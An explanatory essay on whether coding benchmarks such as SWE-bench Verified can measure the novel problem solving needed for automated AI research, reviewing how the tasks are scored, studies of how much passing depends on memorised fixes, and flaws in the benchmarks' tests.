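# Can coding benchmarks measure the novel problem solving that automated AI research would need?

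## What do coding benchmarks test, and what does AI research involve?

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with an agreed way of scoring the answers. Companies and independent researchers use these benchmarks to compare language models and track their progress. Most of the well-known ones take their tasks from bugs that people reported and fixed in public software projects.

Coding scores interest people outside software because a system that could do the work of AI researchers might speed up the development of its own successors, and many people want to know how far off that is. According to *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, forecasters mostly answer by extending trend lines, especially ones that are easy to measure. One of these is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human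 expert would take, that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate. Programming suits this kind of measurement because a computer can easily check the answer.

A model can pass a programming test by remembering the answer, adapting a familiar pattern or working out something new, and its score is the same in each case. How much this matters for forecasts of automated AI research depends on what the tests contain and what AI researchers do.

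### How a SWE-bench task works

Most later coding benchmarks copy or react against *SWE-bench*. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from about 90,000 pull requests (code changes that contributors offer to a project's maintainers) in 12 popular Python projects. They selected the pull requests that maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue (a reported bug or a request for a feature) and that also changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests without and with the rest of the change, and kept the 2,294 tasks in which at least one test went from failing to passing.

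One task comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The reported issue is that Django accepts usernames ending in a line break. The cause is the dollar sign at the end of the pattern Django uses to check usernames. In Python, a dollar sign matches the end of the text but also the spot just before a final line break, while `\Z` matches only the very end. The reference fix, also called the gold patch, is the change a person wrote at the time. It replaces the dollar sign with `\Z` in two validators.

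A model attempting this task receives the text of the issue and the whole Django codebase as it stood before the fix, but not the reference fix or the tests. After the model submits a change, the benchmark software runs two groups of tests. Tests in the first group failed before the change and must now pass, such as one that checks whether a name with a trailing line break is rejected. Tests in the second group already passed and must still pass, which guards against a repair that breaks something else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

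The Django fix is shorter than most. On average, a reference fix changes about 33 lines across three functions in a codebase of some 438,000 lines, so a good part of the job is finding the code to change. In 2023, the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tried, Claude 2, resolved only 1.96% of the issues, working from files that a simple text search had picked out. Today's models usually work as agents, which run in a loop with tools and can read files, execute code and revise their work.

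Some of the tasks were unfair, so OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024) presented a screened subset of 500. OpenAI had 93 Python developers screen a random 1,699 tasks, with three reviewing each task separately, and dropped any task in which at least one reviewer saw a serious flaw. This removed 68.3% of the sample. From the remainder, OpenAI took as many of the long tasks as it could and chose the rest at random. Even so, the reviewers judged that only 45 of the 500 would take a developer more than an hour, and that 196 would take under 15 minutes. The best score on this subset had reached 80.9% by February 2026, when OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on it, citing leaked answers and remaining faults in the tests.

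Scores like these are usually pass@1 figures: the share of tasks that a model solves with a single attempt at each. The term belongs to a family of measures that Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used for an earlier benchmark of 164 short programming exercises. For pass@k, a task counts as solved if at least one of k attempts passes the tests. To estimate it, the evaluator collects n attempts per task, counts the c that pass, and averages this quantity over all tasks:

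$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

With k = 1, the formula reduces to c/n, so a model that passes on 3 of 10 attempts at a task scores 0.3 on it under pass@1, but about 0.92 under pass@5. Pass@5 assumes that someone can pick out the good attempt, and Chen and colleagues describe this person as an oracle who already knows the tests. The gap between the scores matters for AI research because a researcher with five candidate explanations for a result has no oracle to pick the right one.

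### One research project, from question to follow-up

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research and development into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Epoch AI lists over sixty tasks in six categories. A real project gives a better sense of the work than either list, and two 2026 papers on a technique called weight decay show one from beginning to end.

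Training a language model means adjusting its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. Engineers first added it to stop models from fitting their training data too closely. Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, noticed that this reason mostly no longer applies, because language models now train on far more data than they have weights, but that weight decay still pulls the weights towards zero. Apte chose to ask whether one could keep the stabilising effect without the pull, though no fault or complaint had prompted the question.

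The idea came next. In the standard method each step follows the rule

$$W_{t+1} = (1 - \eta_t\lambda)\,W_t - \eta_t U_t$$

where W stands for the weights, U for the correction computed from the data, η for the learning rate (the size of the step) and λ for the strength of the decay. If training settles down and W stops changing, it does so where W = −U/λ, which may be some way from the best weights. Take a toy problem with one weight w and the loss (a/2)(w − c)², which is smallest at w = c. With constant decay, w comes to rest at ac/(a + λ) instead. For a = c = 1 and λ = 0.1, that is 0.91 rather than 1.

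Apte solved this using the Robbins–Monro conditions, a classic result on step sizes in noisy optimisation. They require the step sizes to sum to infinity and their squares to have a finite sum. A pull proportional to the learning rate η can therefore shift the resting point permanently, whereas the total effect of a pull proportional to η² stays bounded. So Apte multiplied the decay by the current learning rate divided by its peak value, which turns the shrinking term into η²λ/η_max.

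To test the rule, Apte trained models of 72 million to 930 million weights with Muon, a recent method for computing the corrections. Apte trained each model twice with identical settings, once with constant decay and once with scaled decay. The code took only a few lines, but the experiment required a lot of computing, with about 200 billion tokens (word fragments) used to train each of the largest models. At that size, the new rule matched the old rule's best result in 264,000 steps instead of 374,000, about 30% fewer.

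Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, suspected that scaled decay appeared 30% better because both methods used identical settings. Over a whole run with Xin's main learning-rate schedule, scaled decay shrinks the weights only about 73% as much as constant decay does, so a shared setting that is too strong for both hurts constant decay more. In a repeat of the comparison on much smaller models, scaled decay had a 1.52-fold computing advantage at the shared setting, but only a 1.03-fold advantage after Xin tuned each method separately. Wen and Hall (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found a similar pattern when they compared ten training methods, several of which were claimed to speed up training 1.4- to 2-fold. With careful tuning, the gain shrank to 1.1-fold on models of 1.2 billion weights.

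Xin's result does not refute Apte's. The share of the advantage that survived tuning grew from about 10% to 21% as the models got bigger, and Apte's models were far bigger still. The trend is uncertain, though, because Xin ran each setting only once at two of the three sizes. A fourth, larger size would have helped, but Xin dropped it because a single run would have taken about 16 days at the measured speed on the one modest graphics processor available. Xin also left one result unexplained. Under a different learning-rate schedule, the ratio between the two methods' best settings was inconsistent with all three of Xin's advance predictions. Whoever continues the work has to decide whether to use the next month of computing for the bigger model, the unexplained ratio or another question.

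Large companies ration computing too. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around 5 billion dollars on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of this went to the final training runs of released models. Most of the rest paid for experiments and other research work, where a badly chosen question or a careless comparison is expensive.

Fixing an issue in SWE-bench overlaps with this work in some places and leaves it out in others.

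| Stage of research | Counterpart in a SWE-bench task | Exercised? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | The issue supplies it | No |
| Forming an idea | The agent must find the cause and think of a repair | Partly |
| Designing an experiment | The agent may write a script to reproduce the bug, but hidden tests decide what counts as success | A little |
| Writing the code | This is the answer | Yes |
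| Running it on scarce compute | The agent can run code, with no large experiments to ration | No |
| Interpreting the result | The agent reads error messages, and the final verdict is automatic | A little |
| Deciding what comes next | The task ends when the agent submits its change | No |

Other benchmarks share SWE-bench's gaps. Chan and colleagues observe that current benchmarks concentrate on software engineering and mostly don't test generating or ranking ideas. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that any task a computer can score against a fixed measure leaves out choosing the candidate hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle the matter, and recognising when an approach has failed and it is time to start over. Xin's contribution was almost entirely the second of these. Apte's code ran correctly, and no hidden test would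 have flagged the comparison.

SWE-bench fully covers only one stage of AI research, engineering, but that stage is a large one. In Owen (2024), *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, eight researchers described forming hypotheses as vital but quick, and coding and debugging as what took up their time. This is a rough guide, since there were only eight interviews and they took place before agents wrote much of the code. Still, a tool that handled the engineering would have saved these researchers many hours, even if it couldn't come up with research ideas.

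### Recall, interpolation and new derivation

The table shows which kinds of work a test covers, but not how a model arrives at a solution. The Django bug is again useful for examining how a model does this.

Recall means reaching an answer by remembering it, or details of it, from training. Django's fix is public, so a model may have read it. OpenAI got Google's Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce the fix given only the task's ID.

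Interpolation means solving an unseen task by combining methods that are well represented in training. For example, a company's private software might check product codes with a pattern that ends in a dollar sign, and mistakenly accept a code followed by a stray line break. No model has been trained on that software, but Python's documentation explains both the dollar sign and the fix, `\Z`, and many public programs contain similar checks. The model still has to diagnose the fault and connect it to this material, but its training already covered everything it needs.

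A new derivation reaches a result through at least one step that no available source contains. Suppose the company now wants a tool that takes any two patterns and finds a text on which they give different results, to keep this kind of bug from coming back, but every published method is too slow for patterns as long as the company's. A model that finds a fast enough method could not have looked it up or pieced it together from published sources.

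People dispute where the boundaries lie, with some reason, because every derivation reuses known parts. The faster method would still consist of loops, comparisons and textbook facts about patterns. A sceptic who cuts the parts small enough can call anything interpolation, while an enthusiast can call the product-code repair original because nobody had made that exact change before. Apte's project is a hard case. Its ingredients were a standard training rule and a classic theorem, and its formula was not new either, since Apte acknowledges that another researcher, Defazio, had introduced it for a different reason. Apte added an argument for the formula that applies to Muon, with proofs and experiments. Two mathematicians might well disagree about whether those proofs contain a step found in no source or only a skilful arrangement of standard ones.

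### New to whom?

Part of the disagreement can be resolved by asking who a result is new to. The repair of the company's product codes is new only to the model, since a programmer at the company may already have done it, whereas an open problem is new to everyone. Kirgis and colleagues tested a case in between. They gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, so the agents could not have read the answers, but the researchers who wrote the papers had already spent months on the questions.

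If a task is kept private or written after a model's training has ended, it is new to the model, which therefore can't recall the answer. But that doesn't mean the task requires a new derivation, and most private bug fixes presumably don't. Conversely, if a model had proposed Apte's formula after training on Defazio's paper, its reasoning might have looked like a discovery, and an outsider would have found it very hard to tell whether it was one.

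Research that is new to everyone doesn't always depend on a new derivation either. Xin's methods all came from earlier work, with the principle of tuning both sides taken from older studies of training methods and the tuning procedure from a Microsoft project, but nobody knew the answer until Xin ran the experiment. A good deal of useful AI research may likewise apply familiar methods to a well-chosen question. If so, a model that only interpolates could do more of it than the word "research" suggests, though someone or something would still need to choose the question.

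### Predicting an ability without exercising it

An issue-fixing score could still be useful to a forecaster, because a test can predict an ability it doesn't exercise. Universities choose doctoral students partly by exams that involve no research, because whatever helps a student in the exam tends to help in the laboratory too. An issue-fixing score would be useful in the same way if models that fix more issues were also better at research, and if this remained true of future models.

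There is some support for such a link. Owen showed the eight researchers sample tests in which an AI system had to carry out a well-defined machine-learning experiment or debug a difficult error. Six of them expected that a system able to pass would automate a substantial share of their working hours. However, these tests were closer to research than fixing a Django bug is, and the researchers' answers were predictions. The evidence from actual attempts at research is less encouraging. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied in the summer of 2026 completed all the engineering in both projects without human help, but the original authors firmly rejected both of the resulting papers. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a wider evaluation of research agents, likewise found that they can pick and implement practical approaches but seldom produce real innovation. Two projects are a very small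 sample, and stronger models have come out since, but they show that an agent can complete the engineering in a research project and still fail at the rest of the research.

A forecaster who relies on an issue-fixing score assumes that whatever raises the score from one model to the next also improves skill at the stages of research the test leaves out. That assumption can fail if the gains come from memorized patches or from training aimed narrowly at bug fixes, even if the score still ranks coding assistants quite accurately.

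## How much of a score on public issues is recall?

Gemini 3 Flash could recite the username fix, but that doesn't show that high scores are mostly memory, because a model can remember a fix without needing the memory to pass. An experienced Django developer might remember the username fix and also be able to work it out in five minutes, so forgetting it would make little difference.

Researchers can show that a model remembers a fix by getting it to produce details that it could not have worked out from its input. Showing that memory explains the model's passes takes a different kind of evidence. Researchers have to remove the memory, or find tasks where the model never had it, and count how many passes disappear.

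### Do models remember the fixes?

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic the text of an issue and the name of the project, but no code, and asked which file needed changing. An answer counted only if it exactly matched the path of a file in the reference fix. On SWE-bench Verified, the models' accuracy ranged from 60% to 76%. On 245 issues from seven other popular projects, including NumPy, pandas and PyTorch, no model exceeded 53%. About a quarter of the issues in each set mentioned the path outright, but the gap remained after the researchers removed them.

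A model could name the right file without remembering the issue. Anyone who knows Django well could guess that the rules for usernames are in a file called `validators.py` in the folder for user accounts. Comparing issues from the same projects helps separate this knowledge from memory of a particular issue. On 217 newer issues from the SWE-bench projects, most of them created after the benchmark, accuracy was still 50% to 68%. So memory of particular issues probably accounts for about ten points, or a little more if some of the newer issues were also in the training data. The rest of the gap could come from familiarity with how the twelve SWE-bench projects are laid out, or from files in the other seven projects being harder to guess.

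Two further tests were more direct checks for recall of the fixes. In one, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that the fix had changed and asked the models to rewrite them from the issue and the rest of the file. They then measured what share of the five-token sequences in each answer also appeared in the real code. The highest overlap was 34.9% on Verified, against 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects and 13.9% on the outside projects. In the other test, a model saw only the lines just before each changed passage, without the issue, and had to write what came next. OpenAI's o3-mini reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 11.7% of the Verified tasks, and Claude 4 Opus in 31.6%. A changed passage can be a single line, so some of these matches may be lucky guesses.

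For its February 2026 analysis, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each Verified task. GPT-5 received the task's ID, the issue, the reference fix and the tests. It had 15 turns with each model to draw out details, and could change its approach after every answer. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each answer contained, on a scale from "none" to "strong". Because GPT-5 knew the fix, it could have given the answer away by accident, so a second judge checked the "strong" cases for leaks. OpenAI staff then reviewed the examples that the company published.

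All three models produced strong cases of recall. GPT-5.2 received a fragment of an issue about Django making a needless database query when a login has no username, and it reproduced exactly the condition that the fix added. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method behind a change to Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, and quoted a comment from the code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash's version of the username fix included the correct line numbers, which are very hard to explain except by memory. OpenAI published examples but no overall rate, so the probe shows that these models remember some fixes but not how many. The probe found fewer and milder cases in SWE-bench Pro, the newer benchmark that OpenAI recommended instead. However, OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken.

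Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) give a rate of recall in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. Human experts split each Verified issue into pieces and showed them to a model one at a time, from the vaguest to the most specific. After each round, they checked whether the model had supplied correct details that it had not yet been shown. Every model tested did so on more than 65% of the tasks. That figure includes tasks where a model named only the right file or function, so it has the same weakness as the file-guessing test. On more than 18% of the tasks, the models supplied lines of the fix or details of the tests. This second figure is more useful, and it falls within the range of 12% to 32% that Liang and colleagues found by a different method.

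A model that can recite a fix when questioned may not use that memory when it solves the task. In *Cross-Context Verification*, Song (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 five times on each of nine Verified tasks, in separate sessions, reasoning that remembered answers would be identical across runs while worked-out answers would vary. For both the username bug and the needless database query, the five answers were identical, took about five seconds each and contained no analysis. For the Astropy change, which the previous Claude model had partly recited to OpenAI's questioner, Opus 4.6 analysed the problem and wrote five different patches.

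A test of one model on nine tasks can only illustrate the point. Reproducing a fix is also an unreliable sign of memory when the fix is short. The username issue, at least as Gemini recited it, already includes the corrected pattern, so a model that had never seen the fix would probably have written the same thing.

### Disguising the code

In OpenAI's analysis, GPT-5.2's success on one Django task is very hard to explain without memory. The task's hidden tests use a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 passed, and in its written reasoning it recalled that Django had added the parameter in about version 4.1. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, including this one. If memory explains all 31, it accounts for about 6 percentage points of the model's score on the 500 tasks. The contribution could be smaller, since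 the model may have guessed some names correctly, or larger, since memory may also have helped on tasks with fair tests.

Chen and colleagues tried to measure the contribution across the whole benchmark. Their software, SchrodingerRepo, disguises a project without changing what the code does, so the bug stays in place. It makes four changes:

- It rewords the issue. One language model writes the new version, a second checks that nothing essential has gone missing, and an engineer reviews the result.
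- It renames the project's own files, folders, classes and functions. Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`, for example, with "Query" turning into "Ledger" in other names too. Names that belong to Python or to outside libraries stay as they are.
- It reorders the functions and classes inside the files that the reference fix touches.
- It rewrites the code around the bug so that it looks different but behaves the same.

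The agent reads and types the new names, and translation software converts its commands back to the original names before running them on the real project. Chen and colleagues ran the benchmark's tests on the reordered and rewritten code to confirm that the bug was still there and everything else still worked. They made three differently disguised versions of each task and averaged the results. Every model used the same simple agent program, with a limit of 250 actions per task.

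With all four changes in place, every model solved fewer tasks:

| Model | Original code | Disguised code | Fall in points | Share of passes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 | 19% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 | 8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 | 25% |

The Gemini result covers only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, so it probably overstates how far the score would fall on the whole benchmark.

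Chen and colleagues also tested each change separately on the other three models. Renaming alone lowered their scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, and no other change lowered them by more than 3.4. Rewording the issue did not affect the two GPT models' scores and lowered DeepSeek's by 2 points, so the models relied little on the exact wording of a familiar issue.

The agents also took more actions on disguised code, with GPT-5.4-mini taking 76% more and DeepSeek more than twice as many. Between 82% and 84% of the extra actions went on finding the relevant code, by moving around the project, searching it, reading files and running small pieces of code. Very few went on editing or testing. On one Django task, an agent needed 37 actions with the original code and 217 with the disguised code, and submitted the same patch both times. Familiar names seem to have helped mainly by showing the agents where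 to look. Without them, an agent may look in the wrong place or run out of actions, so it can fail a task it passed with the original code even if it never remembered the fix.

The disguise also removes clues to what the code does. A programmer who has never used Django can guess that a `QuerySet` is a set of query results, but the disguised name, `LedgerSuite`, suggests accounting. Misleading names like this could make any project harder to understand, even one the model has never seen. Measuring how much of the drop in score comes from the names requires tasks that the model cannot remember.

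### Is the control large enough?

Chen and colleagues ran such a control on 110 issues from after GPT-5.4-mini's release, taken from SWE-rebench, a regularly updated benchmark. The model solved 17.27% of them, or 19 issues, both with and without the disguise. They concluded that the disguise does not itself make the tasks harder, and that the fall on Verified therefore comes from lost familiarity.

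The unchanged pass rate is weaker support than it looks, because the model had only 19 passes to lose. On Verified, GPT-5.4-mini lost about 24% of its passes, and the same proportional loss among 19 would be four or five tasks. If the disguise had made the model fail five of those tasks in a single run and pass no new ones, a standard test for paired results would give a p-value of about 0.06, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Agents also gain and lose a few passes by chance between runs, which could completely hide a loss of this size. The control therefore can't rule out that misleading names caused much of the fall on Verified.

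The number of actions is better evidence, because every task contributes to it, not only the few the model solves. The disguise made GPT-5.4-mini take 76% more actions and read 255% more text on Verified, but only 8% more actions and 22% more text on the newer issues. If the new names were simply confusing, the newer issues should have taken much more work too, so these results favour familiarity as the main explanation. They don't settle whether the model was familiar with the fixes or only with the code. Among the newer issues, the extra effort was greatest in old and widely used projects, where the model could know the code well without having seen the fix.

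The share of passes lost, 8% to 25%, could overstate how much the models depend on remembered fixes, because it also reflects the effect of familiarity with the project and perhaps some confusion. But it could also understate this dependence, because a model that recognises the bug from a reworded description may still recall the fix.

### Sorting the tasks by exposure

*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) leaves the tasks unchanged and tries to identify which fixes each model had probably seen in training. Most companies do not publish their training data, so it infers this in two stages.

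The first stage tests whether the project was in the training data at all. The software looks for snippets that recur within the project and contain a word that is rare elsewhere and hard to guess from the context. It shows the model the text leading up to that word and counts a hit if the word appears among the model's answers. If a model that had never seen the project would score a hit with probability P₀, the chance of getting at least k hits from n snippets is

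$$p = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} P_0^{\,i}\,(1-P_0)^{n-i}$$

For example, if P₀ = 0.1, such a model would average 2 hits on 20 snippets and would get 6 or more only about 1% of the time, so 6 hits would be good evidence that the project was in the training data. The full method also gives more weight to words that are rarer or harder to guess.

The second stage checks, without questioning the model, whether the fix was still in the project's code on the date the model's training data ended. Companies tend to train on recent copies of public projects, so if Django's username check still used `\Z` on that date, a model trained on Django was probably trained on the corrected line, even if its training data never included the original pull request. The software compares each part of the fix with the later code. If the match is unclear, it puts the later code into the buggy version and runs the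 tests.

Wu and colleagues checked the method on three open models whose training data is public. On SWE-bench Verified, it ranked a randomly chosen exposed task above a randomly chosen clean one more than 90% of the time. They then applied it to public leaderboard entries, each a model paired with agent software, and compared each entry's score on all 500 tasks with its score on the clean ones.

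| Model and release | All tasks | Clean tasks | Relative fall | Fall with the original mix of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 22.4% | 12.9% | 42.5% | 33% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 47.2% | 33.3% | 29.4% | 24% |
| Claude 3.5, June 2024 | 62.8% | 51.8% | 17.6% | 12% |
| Claude 4, May 2025 | 76.8% | 70.1% | 8.7% | 4% |
| Doubao-Seed, May 2025 | 78.8% | 74.7% | 5.2% | 2% |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 71.8% | 64.4% | 10.3% | 6% |

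Wu and colleagues summarise the trend as a shrinking drop in scores, from about 40% for 2023 models to 5% for 2025 models. The 5% is the best case, Doubao-Seed. Scores for the other 2025 models they tested fell by 9% to 15%, which is still clearly less than the drop for 2023 models.

The last column of the table, recalculated from their counts, adjusts for the clean tasks being harder on average. Tasks that would take a developer one to four hours make up 8% of the benchmark but 14% of the clean tasks for Claude 4, so a model would score lower on the clean tasks even if it remembered nothing. Weighting each difficulty group by its share of the full benchmark removes this effect. The drop in score is then roughly half as large for the 2025 models in the table, but still large for GPT-4.

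The most striking result in *BenchChecker* is that the scores of all ten top leaderboard entries fell by at least 20% on tasks of one to four hours, while most of the falls on shorter tasks were under 10%. Wu and colleagues infer that models rely more on memory as bugs get harder. This may be right, but the group has only 42 tasks, and no more than 25 of them are clean. The best entry using Claude 4 solved 14 of the 42 and 6 of the 25. At its original rate it would have solved about 8 of the 25, so its fall amounts to about two tasks. The ten results are also not independent, because the entries faced the same tasks and seven of them used Claude 4 models. Falls on the medium tasks of a Java benchmark were larger, at about 40% on average, but the models there were older and the clean groups were again small, with 23 to 31 tasks.

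The definition of a clean task is also a problem. The first stage found every SWE-bench project in the training data of every closed model, so the sorting depends entirely on whether the fixed code survived. Most of the fixes date from before 2023, so a clean task is usually one whose code someone later removed or rewrote, not one too recent for the model to have seen. Code that people keep rewriting may be harder to work with to begin with, which would exaggerate the effect of exposure. The effect could also be understated, because a model may have been trained on a "clean" fix from an older copy of the project or an online discussion.

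Despite these problems, the results show that a newer model can memorize more tasks yet depend less on having memorized them. When models were given the code just before a change and had to continue it, Liang and colleagues found exact matches on 12.1% of tasks for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 21.4% for Claude 4 Sonnet. The newer model therefore appeared to have memorized more, but its drop in score on clean tasks was smaller, at 8.7% compared with 17.6%. The simplest explanation is that it could solve many of the memorized tasks without relying on memory.

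Having seen the fix does not guarantee a pass either. Wu and colleagues found 30 tasks that all ten top entries failed, even though the models had probably seen the fixes. In 16 of these, the agents changed the wrong part of the code. For example, one Django bug needed a one-line change to a function for naming time zones, but one agent edited a different function in the database code.

### Do passing patches look like the originals?

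A third approach is to compare passing patches with the fixes people wrote. *DDBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for 60 bugs in distributed systems, which are programs such as databases that run across several machines. These bugs are also public and already fixed, so recall is possible. Ten models produced 204 passing patches, of which 44 shared no line with the original fix. The comparison software could fully analyse 155 of the patches that did share a line. Of these, 5 contained the original fix, 38 did the same thing in slightly different code, and most of the rest overlapped with the fix only in part.

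Yan and colleagues then read the agents' work on the 53 patches closest to the originals. Of these, 47 were for six bugs with few natural fixes, so competent programmers would probably have written much the same code. The models also did no better on older bugs or in more popular projects, where memorisation might be expected to help. Yan and colleagues found no strong evidence of memorisation, though they accept that comparing patches can't rule it out. An agent could have memorised which part of a program was at fault and still write a patch that looks original. The result also may not apply to SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks have circulated much more widely.

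Anthropic has looked for memorised patches in SWE-bench. According to *Section 6*, an online summary of the company's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, pass rates stayed stable however strictly Anthropic filtered out tasks with signs of memorisation. This suggests that the scores don't depend much on recited patches, but the filter, like the comparison in *DDBench*, can't detect memory that leaves no visible trace.

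### A range, but no single figure

For models released in 2025 and early 2026, the evidence suggests that recall accounts for about 2% to 25% of passes. The low end comes from BenchChecker, where the 2025 models lost 2% to 10% of their score on clean tasks with the same mix of difficulty. The high end comes from SchrodingerRepo. If a model scores 80%, between 2 and 20 of those points would come from recall. The lower half of the range seems more likely for memory of the fix itself, because the larger losses on SchrodingerRepo's disguised projects also reflect general familiarity with the code. The share was higher for the earliest models, perhaps a third for GPT-4.

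The range is wide partly because people can reasonably disagree about what counts as recall. Suppose an agent finds the Django bug quickly because it knows where Django keeps its validators. That is memory, and it wouldn't help with a company's private software. But human programmers also rely on knowing their own codebase, and an AI system working at an AI company could become familiar with the code there. Counting only remembered fixes gives a lower figure than counting all knowledge of the project.

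Even with an agreed definition, memory and skill overlap. If a model remembers a fix that it could also have worked out, the score can't show which one produced the pass. The cleanest experiment would train the same model twice, with and without the fixes, and compare the results. For a leading model, that would mean paying for a second training run. The methods described here are substitutes, and each removes either too much or too little. None of these studies tested the strongest systems of late 2026, and three of the four models in the SchrodingerRepo experiment were small, cheap versions.

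Forecasters who extend trend lines care more about how fast a score rises than about its level, and memorised fixes evidently did not produce the rise in the scores in *BenchChecker*. Between GPT-4 and Doubao-Seed, scores rose by 56 points on all 500 tasks and by 62 on the clean tasks. The sets of clean tasks differ somewhat between the two models, so the extra 6 points may mean little. If anything, memorised fixes made the older models look better than they were.

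## What do resolved issues reward once recall is set aside?

If recall explains no more than about a quarter of the passes, the rest must come from some kind of skill. The tasks show what the work involves, but a model gets credit only for fixes that the tests accept. In both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, some tests reject correct fixes and others accept faulty ones.

### Small repairs in well-known projects

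Brand and Denain (2025) reviewed the benchmark for Epoch AI in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* and concluded that it consists mostly of simple bug fixes. About 87% of the tasks are bug fixes, 9% are feature requests, and the rest reorganise code without changing what it does. The fixes are also short. The reference fix changes an average of five lines for the 39% of tasks that the benchmark's reviewers expected to take under 15 minutes, 14 lines for the 52% rated at 15 minutes to an hour, and 50 lines for the 8% rated at one to four hours. The reviewers expected only three tasks to take longer.

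Their estimates may be too low. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had engineers complete four of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes, which took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are too few to correct the whole scale. The estimates also assumed an engineer who already knew the project, and METR's engineers may not have, so some of the extra time may have gone to learning it.

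Nobody seems to have measured how much of their time engineers spend locating the fault in these tasks, but researchers have timed agents. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, timed three open models on a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro, where the fixes often span several files. The weakest model, Inkling, spent 42% to 51% of its time reading and searching, depending on the agent software. The two stronger models spent between 30% and 58% of their time testing and building the code. Searching also affects whether an agent succeeds, since many of the failures Wu and colleagues examined came from changing the wrong part of the code.

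Sometimes the issue makes the search unnecessary by suggesting a fix. Brand and Denain describe a bug in SymPy, a Python library for algebra, whose reporter also proposed a repair. The maintainers merged a slightly different fix that changed five lines. Other researchers have called such hints leaked solutions. Brand and Denain disagree because many projects ask people to suggest a fix when they report a bug, so a benchmark without these hints would be less realistic. That is a good defence of the benchmark as a test of everyday maintenance, but the hints mean that some of the passes required very little diagnosis.

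### Is finding a fault already a kind of research?

All this suggests that the tasks mainly reward interpolation. A person has already fixed every one of these bugs, usually with a few lines of ordinary Python and, by the reviewers' estimate, in under an hour. It is unlikely that many of those fixes contain a step found in no available source, and the selection process makes it even less likely. Jimenez and colleagues kept only merged changes that came with tests, which favours small, isolated bugs. OpenAI later removed issues whose descriptions were too vague, so a problem that nobody yet knew how to state would never have made it into the benchmark.

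A defender of these scores could reply that this argument is based only on the finished patch. A five-line change may take an hour of difficult reasoning. The symptom can appear far from its cause, so the engineer has to guess at an explanation, work out what else would be true if the guess were right, check it and often start again. Scientists work in much the same way. Dan and colleagues found that agents that ran tests after their last edit had roughly twice the odds of solving a task, with the agent software, programming language and length of the run held constant. That doesn't prove that testing caused the success, but we would expect this result if the tasks rewarded checking a guess.

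Finding a fault does take reasoning, as the reply says, but interpolation can also take a great deal of it, since fitting known methods to an unseen program may be hard. The more important difference from research is what the solver can take for granted at the start. In a SWE-bench task, something is wrong, the cause is somewhere in the code provided, and a fix exists. Xin could assume none of this when looking into Apte's weight-decay result, and had to suspect a problem before diagnosing it.

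This kind of fault-finding would still be useful in an AI company, where researchers spend many hours debugging. It is more doubtful that SWE-bench Verified measures it in unfamiliar code. According to Brand and Denain, nearly half the tasks come from Django, over 80% come from five projects, and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. A model trained on Django's code and years of discussion about it is familiar with the project, much as a long-serving maintainer would be, even if it can't recall the particular fix.

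### Tests written for one past fix

The developers who wrote the tests in these benchmarks were checking one change to their own project. They could see that change and had often discussed it at length, so they had no reason to make the tests work for a different solution by someone who had missed the discussion. OpenAI gives an example from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code for errors.

Pylint includes pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of the classes in a piece of software. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, the notes programmers add to say what kind of value a variable should hold. In the user's example, a variable `a` is hinted as text but defaults to `None`. The user wanted the diagram to show `a : String`.

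The developer who fixed this put part of the new code into a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, and the new tests begin by importing that function. An agent could read the hints correctly, draw exactly the diagram the user wanted, and put the code in a function called `read_type_hint`, or in one that already exists. When the benchmark software loaded the test file, Python wouldn't find `get_annotation` and would stop with an import error before running any tests. The agent would get the same score as if it had done nothing.

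OpenAI calls tests like these too narrow, because they enforce a detail of how the original developer wrote the fix. Other tests are too wide, because they check for behaviour that the issue doesn't describe. For example, one change to SymPy fixed three issues with a function that solves equations of the form xⁿ = a (mod p). The benchmark task describes only one of them, which is that the function misses the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. Models often fixed that issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

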